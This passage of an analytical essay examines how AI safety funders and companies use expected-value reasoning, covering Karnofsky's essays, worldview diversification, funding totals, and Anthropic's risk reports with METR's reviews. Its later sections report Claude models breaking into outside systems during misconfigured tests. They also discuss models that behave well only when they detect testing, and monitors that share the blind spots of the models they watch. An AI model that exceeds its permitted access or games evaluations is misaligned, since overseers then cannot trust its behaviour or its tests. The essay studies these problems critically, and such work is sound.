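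Anthropic's constitution fails the first check for a similar reason. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model uses a list of written principles, the constitution, to criticise and revise its own answers, and is then trained on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this method and a later version, which draws its principles from members of the public, among several already moving in the direction they recommend. Anthropic could have used their arguments in a later revision of the constitution, but the basic idea of training a model on principles can't have come from them.

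Anthropic's constitution also shows that a company can adopt norms without the negotiation that was supposed to justify them. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claims about its constitutional method, which nobody had independently evaluated.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a more promising candidate because of its date. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. This is close to the view that preferences are evidence of values rather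 than the goal itself.

OpenAI's stated reason, however, is that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Any company would run into this practical problem as its models took on longer and more varied work, so the new Model Spec fails the third check and probably the fourth. It also bases the other values on faithfulness to human intent, which makes it closer to serving an individual's wishes than a set of norms for a social role would be. OpenAI sets the limits on what its models may do, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted everyone affected to negotiate them.

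The critique's best-documented effect so far is on other critics. Smart and colleagues name it as one of the starting points for their audit. Several of their audit questions closely follow the critique's theses, including whether a paper treats values as preferences and whether its approach maximises utility.

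## How funders of AI safety limit reliance on a single calculation

Some of the earliest doubts about expected value estimates came from people who used them to decide where to give money. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. He kept meeting donors who thought that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to make them better than any alternative. He thought these donors were making a statistical mistake.

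### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, compares donating to choosing a restaurant. One restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating website similarly gives less weight to averages based on few reviews, by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real ones. By that method, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the older one scores (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70.

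He wanted donors to treat charities in the same way. Before seeing an estimate, a donor has a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects usually do. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the donor's best guess should be

(m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

where m is the average of the prior, s is its standard deviation, x is the estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose that $1 million grants save 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and somebody estimates that a new project would save 1,000. If e is 50 lives, the best guess is 820. If e is 100, it falls to 550, and if e is 1,000, it is only 109, barely more than for an ordinary grant.

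A donor who compares many charities needs some such correction even if no single estimate is biased. If ten projects would each save 100 lives, and the estimates have a standard error of 50, the highest estimate will be about 177 on average. A donor who chooses the project with that estimate will overestimate its effect by about 77 lives on average. This is the optimiser's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's essay as an earlier answer to it, although Karnofsky did not use the name.

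Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, in which a wizard promises an enormous payoff. He measured value in standard deviations of the prior, set the prior's average to zero, and imagined a claim of size X with an error just as large. The best guess is then X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Once the claim is above 1, a larger promise therefore lowers the estimated value of the offer. Assuming a 99.99 per cent chance that the wizard is lying does not have this effect, because 0.0001 × X still grows with X.

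The result depends heavily on the bell curve. A bell curve gives an action ten standard deviations above average a probability below 10⁻²³, so using one means assuming that enormous opportunities hardly exist. Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither this curve nor its logarithmic version suits such cases. Suppose one project in 1,000 would save 10,000 lives and the rest would save none, and a rough calculation predicts 10,000 lives saved for every good project and for 1 per cent of the useless ones. A project with that estimate has about a 9 per cent chance of being good, so its expected value is around 910 lives. A bell curve with the same average and spread, and an error as large as the estimate, would put the expected value at about 20 lives. For AI safety, nobody has a record of averted catastrophes to show which prior is right.

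Ord also pointed out that none of this was an argument against maximising expected value, only against calculating it badly, and Karnofsky agreed. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the essay and co-founded Anthropic ten years later, objected that even if expected value was the right goal, thinking in those terms could be like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He also doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty, because most of the feared technologies were too distant or too poorly understood for anyone to do much about them.

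### One long chain or many weak arguments

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might help people settle space. In his example, a cautious donor uses "sequence thinking", which puts everything into one calculation. She halves the estimate for the vaccines because the evidence may be too optimistic, and halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. She cuts the estimate for space research by 95 per cent because it is speculative, by 75 per cent because of doubts about the organisation, by 80 per cent because experts prefer vaccines, and by another 95 per cent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record.

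Together, these penalties divide the estimate for space research by 8,000 and the estimate for the vaccines by 4. Space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines, which it easily could be with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in the calculation.

A donor using "cluster thinking" treats the calculation, expert opinion and the track record as separate perspectives, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another then carries no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better. Karnofsky defended this partly by showing how easily one wrong estimate can distort a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson had used ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely, to justify paying to have his body frozen after death. If the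 true probability of one he put at 50 per cent was 10⁻⁵, his final probability was 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky added that good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let any of them dominate.

Cluster thinking is hard to check, however. Karnofsky admitted that it leads him to tell people he sees nothing wrong with their reasoning but gives it little weight. He thought sequence thinking was better for discovering new ideas, and that the world probably had too little of it.

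Cluster thinking also puts new causes at a disadvantage. In 2014 AI safety had few established experts behind it and no track record, partly because it was new, so a donor who treated these as separate objections would partly have been counting its newness twice. Taken strictly, both of Karnofsky's essays implied that donors should wait for better evidence before funding AI safety, however high the stakes. Two years later he thought the evidence was good enough, and AI risk was one of the subjects of *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

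### Dividing the money between outlooks

By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had enough money to transform several small fields at once. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he explained how it would choose between them. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

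His main example shows what happens without such a policy. Malaria nets save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against caging hens spare about 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen gains two years of life that are 25 per cent better, $100 buys the equivalent of 10,000 hen-years. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a hen matters 1 per cent as much as a person, and otherwise doesn't matter at all. The campaigns are then worth 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 human years per $100, ten times as much as the nets, so maximising expected value means spending all the money on the hens. If future people count, the same kind of reasoning can lead to spending all of it on preventing extinction.

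One of Karnofsky's arguments for spreading money across worldviews is consistent with maximising expected value. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does five units of good under the best of them and one unit under each of the others. Spending ten times that sum on the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while splitting the same total evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. But the even split does less good if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and calculations about the far future produce much larger gaps. Karnofsky acknowledged this limit, but he considered the worldviews roughly comparable because he didn't take such gaps literally, for reasons he linked to cluster thinking.

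His other main argument does without a single total. He imagines the worldviews as different people who must agree how to use a fortune before they know which of them will receive it. They might well agree that whoever receives it should fund everyone's best opportunities before spending more on their own cause. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from the foundation that supplies most of the money, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share any winnings. Good Ventures planned to divide its money into "buckets", each to be spent as a person with particular values would spend it. One set of values gives most weight to the long-term future, and others to people or animals in the nearer term. In early 2018 Open Philanthropy expected the long-termist buckets to receive at least half of the total.

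Another, technical reason to avoid a common scale is that the result can depend on which unit you use. Suppose you think a hen is equally likely to count for a hundredth or a millionth of a person. If you average the hen's value in people, a hen is worth about 1/200 of a person. If you average the person's value in hens, a person is worth about 500,000 hens. These answers differ by a factor of 2,500 even though your beliefs are the same, and that difference could determine whether you give everything to hens or nothing.

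### Objections to the buckets

The size of each bucket is a matter of judgement. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that he and his colleagues had not worked out how to set the shares, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, had the final say. Critics like Cremer and Kemp, who wanted funders to have less control over the field, could fairly reply that although the policy funds several worldviews, it does not broaden the group of people who choose them.

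Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed budgets can also waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose the last $1 million spent on health saves 200 lives this year and 100 next year, while the last $1 million spent on hens spares 100 million this year and 200 million next year. Moving $1 million from hens to health this year, and moving it back next year, saves 100 more lives and spares 100 million more hens. Funders could allow such trades between buckets, but Sempere thinks this would only patch a deeper problem. Defenders of the policy reply that maximising a single total has bad results too, and that a few large buckets are a reasonable compromise.

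For AI safety, a more serious limitation is that a funder can still maximise expected value within each bucket. The policy prevents the funder from redirecting the malaria money because of a calculation about the far future, but the funder can still use that calculation to decide how to spend the long-termist half, where fanaticism is most likely to cause trouble.

Karnofsky also wanted Open Philanthropy to keep its options open, and here the policy seems to have worked. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, who spent most of his career there on global health, recalls that he at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Both programmes kept hiring, whereas a funder that backed only its leaders' best guess would have had to close one. When Berger changed his mind, the organisation already had an experienced AI team.

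### When nobody can tell whether a grant helps

Splitting a budget helps little if a funder cannot tell whether a grant will do good or harm. If you help a stranger across the road, you may delay a driver, who then conceives a different child, whose descendants could include a tyrant or a great doctor. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that we can ignore such effects, because we have no more reason to expect the tyrant than the doctor. But she used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Much AI safety work fits this description. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might prevent a disaster, or it might make the model easier to sell and speed up the race to build a more dangerous one.

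Some philosophers think that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose a $10 million grant might reduce the risk of extinction by up to one in a million or increase it by up to one in two million. With 8 billion people alive, the grant's expected effect ranges from 8,000 lives saved to 4,000 lost. The health charity from the earlier examples would save 5,000 lives with the same money. Under a rule called maximality, you may choose any option unless another is better on every probability in the range. The rule therefore permits both the AI grant and the health charity. Saving an extra 100 lives with either option would not settle the choice, just as an extra dollar did not settle the choice between the egg and the wedding album.

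Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the distant effects of saving lives are uncertain too, so someone who counts them might not be required to prefer malaria nets to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the argument further in a series of essays in 2025. He observed that AI safety work has many consequences that nobody has thought of, and he saw no reason to assume that they cancel out. He advised people who care impartially about everyone, now and in the future, to suspend judgement about whether such work does good on balance. They would have to choose what to fund for some other reason.

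These arguments help correct false precision, but the ends of a range are also guesses. If the AI grant's range ran from 5,500 to 8,000 lives saved, the grant would beat the health charity on every probability, and maximality would require funding it. A funder can sometimes narrow the range by finding out, for example, whether companies have used earlier safety research to make their products more powerful. The conclusion is also weaker for donors who care mainly about the next few decades, because fewer unforeseen effects have time to accumulate.

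### Options that are good enough

Engineers and policy analysts take a more practical approach to deep uncertainty by looking for an option that does well enough in as many plausible scenarios as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad examined this norm, called robust satisficing, in a 2022 paper on long-term policy.

Suppose an AI disaster could take the form of a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control or large-scale misuse by people. One ambitious research programme would do 200 units of good in the first scenario and none in the others. A mix of smaller grants would do 10 units of good in the first and 30 in each of the others. If the scenarios are equally likely, the research programme has the higher expected value, about 67 units compared with 23. But if 20 units is good enough, a robust satisficer would choose the mix, because it reaches that level in two scenarios and the research programme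 does so in only one.

Mogensen and Thorstad were sympathetic to the norm but raised two difficulties. First, counting scenarios may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. If an analyst divides the sudden takeover into three versions, the research programme succeeds in three scenarios out of five and the mix in two, although nothing about the world has changed. Second, it is unclear why a funder should settle for "good enough" when it could look for the most robust option.

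Coefficient Giving describes its approach to AI in similar terms. Berger writes in his letter that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its bets and supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". He doesn't mention robust satisficing, and any sensible investor might describe their approach the same way.

### What a cautious donor is cautious about

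Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, built models in 2023 to compare causes for donors who dislike risk. The results depended on what kind of risk the donor disliked. In a simplified version, a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing squares every probability before multiplying it by the stakes. Suppose a grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, but this donor values it at 8 × 10⁹ × (10⁻⁵)² = 0.8 lives, and should instead support a health charity that is certain to save one life.

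Another donor worries about how the world will turn out, whoever is responsible. If the grant raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 90.001 per cent, the calculation is

8 × 10⁹ × (0.90001² − 0.9²) ≈ 144,000 lives

This caution nearly doubles the value of the grant. Rethink Priorities used more elaborate formulas and similarly found that caution about wasting one's own money lowers the estimated value of AI safety work, while caution about catastrophe raises it. A third kind of caution, a dislike of unknown probabilities, also tends to lower it.

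Many donors probably feel the first kind of caution most strongly, but it is hard to defend morally. The people at risk have no reason to care which donor saves them. If thousands of donors each decline to fund a project because it will probably fail, together they may pass up a good chance of preventing a disaster.

### How much the largest funder has spent

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015, and its early grants varied widely in size. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. It also gave a grant of only $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. The letter gives recent totals for technical safety research, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a broader total.

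| Year | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | not given | over $1 billion expected |

Counts by outsiders tend to be lower, because some grants are not public, as *AI safety funder bulletin* notes.

Berger attributes the rise in technical funding in 2025 to better AI models, which made it easier to run useful experiments. The field's shortage shifted from promising research directions to money and people. The increase in 2026 was much larger because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations. Neither explanation relies on a new estimate of the number of lives at stake.

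The funder still uses calculation. Berger writes that it has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, sometimes even across causes, as one would to maximise a single total. A Coefficient Giving newsletter also announced a guide to its back-of-the-envelope estimates. But the funder now has fewer people check each decision. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation. Having fewer checks may be right if time is short, but it leaves cluster thinking with fewer perspectives to draw on.

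Funding for other worldviews has also grown. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the funder and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, including $1 billion for 2026. The $1 billion is close to the expected total for AI safety that year, although a calculation that counted 10¹⁶ future lives would rank the two causes far apart.

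But the buckets may all depend on the same source of money. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says this would tie independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the valuations fell by 80 per cent, and suspects that some of the field's main donors are heavily exposed. Funding for malaria nets is now exposed too. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation welcomes the funder's promise of future equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity.

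### Whether outside critics mattered

Karnofsky's essays of 2011 and 2014 came before the criticisms by Matthews, Srinivasan and the others discussed earlier, so those criticisms could not have influenced them. He was arguing with donors who wanted more calculation. Most of the people he credited in 2014 with similar ideas were insiders, including his former colleague Nick Beckstead and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The later work on cluelessness and robustness also came largely from insiders, including Greaves, Mogensen and Thorstad, who all worked at the Global Priorities Institute.

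It is harder to judge whether Matthews and Srinivasan influenced worldview diversification, since Karnofsky announced it a year after they published their articles. He cited neither of them, and GiveWell was already considering animals, global health and catastrophic risks together in 2014. There is much stronger evidence that his own earlier doubts influenced the policy. It came after them, and when he explained it he referred to cluster thinking, which he used to justify treating the worldviews as comparable. Another reason for the policy was having too much money for any one small field, so the fourth check is less certain. The policy clearly affected how much money AI safety received, but there is little sign that it affected which experiments researchers ran.

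The increases in AI spending since 2024 came after nearly all the critiques, but the funder attributes them to progress in AI and the prospect of more money. The increases also made the field depend even more on one large funder, contrary to what several critics wanted.

Karnofsky mentions outsiders once in his case for diversification, in a list of practical benefits. He wrote that people, including journalists, had sometimes questioned Open Philanthropy's motives for funding less conventional causes, and he hoped that also funding more familiar ones would make its values easier to understand.

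## The safety engineers' charge and the risk reports of AI companies

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's deployed models carried a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, was one of the four main authors. The company's later reports rely on several arguments at once, much as he had advised donors to do. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written similar documents for decades, but some researchers who draw on their discipline think AI safety looks for danger too much in the machine and too little in the people and organisations around it.

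### Safety as a property of the whole system

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) takes its idea of safety from system safety, a branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT. Leveson treats safety as a property that emerges from how components interact, and she counts operators, managers and procedures among the components. In her account, an accident happens when nobody enforces the limits that keep those interactions safe.

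A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why safety engineers examine more than the software. An Uber test car kept reclassifying a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not brake in time. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The remaining safety driver was watching television on her phone. Better software or a second employee might have saved the pedestrian.

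Dobbe and colleagues direct the idea against "value alignment", the attempt to build machines that learn what people value. Gilbert was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where researchers developed that approach. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers who want a machine to learn people's values assume that there is a settled answer to learn, and that the machine is merely uncertain about it.
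2. Often there is no settled answer, because the people affected have never agreed on a standard.
3. Mathematics can't supply an agreement that doesn't exist.
4. So the people affected have to work out the standard themselves, and correct it as they see the consequences.

Suppose a region uses AI to dispatch ambulances and sets it to minimise the average response time. Nine in ten calls come from the city, where ambulances take 9 minutes to arrive. They take 19 minutes to reach the villages, so the average is 10. The system then moves ambulances into the city, which cuts the response time there to 7 minutes and raises it to 27 in the villages. The average falls to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 27 = 9 minutes. The system has improved its objective function, the quantity it is built to optimise, but the service is now less safe for villagers, even though it is safer for people in the city.

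Dobbe and colleagues call this a hard choice, a term they borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they have similar importance but neither is better and they aren't equal, like the egg and the wedding album. Chang was writing about choices made by one person. When a choice involves many people with unequal power, it becomes political, and Dobbe and colleagues want developers to learn from dissent, for example by treating villagers' anger as a sign that the objective is wrong.

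As with the oximeters, an average can hide who is harmed, but the villagers still need the 27-minute figure to make their case. A more serious limit of feedback is that somebody has to survive the mistake and report it. Dobbe and colleagues hope feedback will let developers address safety problems "exhaustively", but AI safety researchers worry most about mistakes that nobody could correct afterwards. Someone has to imagine those mistakes in advance and judge how likely they are.

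Two related critiques are closer to engineering practice. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents and argued that the field's technical vocabulary explains only some of them. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on safety-critical software, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI companies confuse alignment with safety. She wanted them to specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and assess its risks under those conditions. This approach suits an ambulance dispatch system much better than a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

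### The objection to worst cases

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to starting from the worst thing AI could do. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 records on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. They examined the assumptions meant to make each paper's story plausible, because nobody can verify the probability of an existential catastrophe.

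In the papers they reviewed, Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations, and descriptions of AI as a rival person. Some papers defined dangerous AI as AI that has become conscious, although an unconscious machine could do just as much damage. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They recommend paying less attention to the greatest possible harm and more to how AI is built into society now, because any future catastrophe would have to start from there.

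The recommendation is sensible, but the sample doesn't represent AI safety very well. Like the co-authorship data, it leaves out forum posts and preprints. Search terms such as "rogue AI" and "human extinction" also favoured dramatic papers over ones such as a study of how to monitor a coding agent. The review is good evidence that journals have printed weak arguments about extinction, but its political history is less reliable. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he is one of the idea's most vocal opponents.

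### What companies now publish

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company plans to use stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Companies can test whether a model has reached a threshold without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They have also begun to write structured safety arguments, which divide a claim such as "this system is safe enough to use" into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Companies collect these arguments in risk reports. When something goes wrong, incident investigations trace the failure back to its causes.

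Thresholds are based on measurements of the model, so the engineers' objection applies to them. Anthropic decided that its models needed filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it introduced the filters in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these contractor chats until April 2026, which no test of the model would have revealed.

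Incident investigations come closer to what the engineers want. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed some. It scanned a broader selection of 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as bad as the four.

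A company can also misuse this kind of explanation. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin lists this letter among the company's failings, and Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but the model is also part of the system, and a better model might have realised that its targets were real and stopped.

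The evaluator METR has moved towards studying whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and the risk that some would end up running outside the companies' control. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that, for misalignment, regularly assessing a company was much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

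### Anthropic's argument beside an expected value calculation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Someone calculating the expected harm from a model with hidden bad goals would multiply four quantities:

Expected harm = P(bad goals) × P(able to act on them unnoticed) × P(safeguards fail) × size of harm

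Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The calculation would then add the results for other kinds of misalignment. Most of these quantities have a counterpart in Anthropic's argument.

| Part of the calculation | Anthropic's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Probability of bad goals | Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely" |
| Probability of acting unnoticed | Strong covert capabilities are "unlikely" |
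| Probability that safeguards fail | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such a model |
| Size of harm | A single category, "catastrophic" |
| Dangers missing from the sum | The analysis of threats is "sufficient" |
| Total | Risk is "low", up from "very low" in February |

Anthropic still gives probabilities, but in words instead of numbers. In two other claims, it uses the language of expected value, judging that the "expected harm" is low from both known misalignment and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

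Words make it hard to see how the claims combine. Suppose one reader takes the three probabilities to be 2, 15 and 40 per cent, which gives a 0.12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another takes them to be 5, 30 and 50 per cent, which gives 0.75 per cent. Both readings are reasonable. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 1,200 on the first reading and 7,500 on the second.

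Anthropic bases "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence, each of which supports only a weaker conclusion on its own. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and its review of how it actually trained the models, each suggest only "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4 and each line of evidence halves them, they end at 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. If the four lines share a flaw and together count as only one, the odds end at 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent.

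A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. This is an obvious candidate for a shared flaw, because it would undermine both the tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its argument, and METR (2026) had raised it in March when reviewing an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6.

An expected value calculation would also end by comparing harms and benefits. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discusses the benefits of its frontier work separately. The policy behind these reports does not specify how much benefit would justify a given harm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the policy's basic principle as flexibility plus a "strong argument". Calvin complained that this version dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show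 that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Both descriptions are fair, but an outsider can't tell from a word like "low" how much risk would make Anthropic stop.

### Why METR agreed and was still dissatisfied

In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published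 evidence did.

Rejecting a flawed argument matters even when one accepts its conclusion, as some invented figures show. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has bad goals, a 10 per cent chance that such a model could act on them unnoticed, and a 20 per cent chance that safeguards would then fail. Its estimate of the risk is 0.04 per cent. A reviewer might put the same three chances at 40, 0.2 and 50 per cent and also get 0.04 per cent. If the company then builds a model that could certainly act unnoticed, Anthropic's estimate rises to 0.4 per cent and the reviewer's to 20 per cent.

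The doubt about detection matters just as much. If Anthropic's methods would lead it to rate the risk "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 per cent of the time when it is high, a reader who began by thinking low and high risk equally likely should be only 54 per cent confident that the risk is low after seeing that rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A veto right still makes favourable reviews weaker evidence, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks. Under newer terms that Anthropic announced that month, six METR staff have access similar to employees', and the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

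### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic does use a number in its separate analysis of AI that speeds up AI research. If progress becomes too fast, people may not have time to make the next model safe, so the company set an early warning threshold at a twofold acceleration. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk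 of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, and errors in either direction are equally likely, there is a 44 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance somewhat. Even so, "not yet" gave readers a false precision that a probability would have avoided. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a number can disguise a guess, but in this case a phrase without a number hid how close the estimate was to 2.

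Outsiders could not easily have discovered this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because they don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because training has taught it to pass them.

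### Engineers who want more numbers

Many safety engineers would find Anthropic's verbal categories too vague, not too mathematical. American aviation guidance sets a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and also expect analysts to quantify the remaining risk and state how uncertain the estimate is.

Engineers cannot confirm the aviation figure by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident of it, they would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They therefore have to work from the failure rates of components. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a shared software fault disables all three once in a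 million hours, the risk of losing them together is about a thousand times higher.

The calculation is therefore only as good as the analysis of how components interact, which is Leveson's subject, and the two approaches need each other. The same problem arises when Anthropic uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, because the monitor may miss the very things the monitored model gets wrong. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would make the company look much safer than it is.

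Keivan Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, adapts some of these standards in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. The worst case matters most to safety researchers, and they learn more from the 0.1 per cent of cases that a system gets wrong than from a score of 99.9 per cent.

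Navaie doesn't want to apply the one-in-a-billion target to AI, because AI lacks aviation's accident records and well-defined kinds of failure, and AI systems keep changing. Navaie thinks stricter evidence should be required when the possible harm is more severe. The proposed code includes independent verification and structured records of uncertainty, with quantified estimates of the remaining risk. Navaie doesn't promise that the code can certify any system as safe, since no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

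In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to find faults in its central claim. The sample was small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. But if 28 per cent of alignment papers had such support, a random sample of ten would include none only about 4 per cent of the time. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, but a separate audit of eight papers found hardly any structured or quantified accounts of uncertainty.

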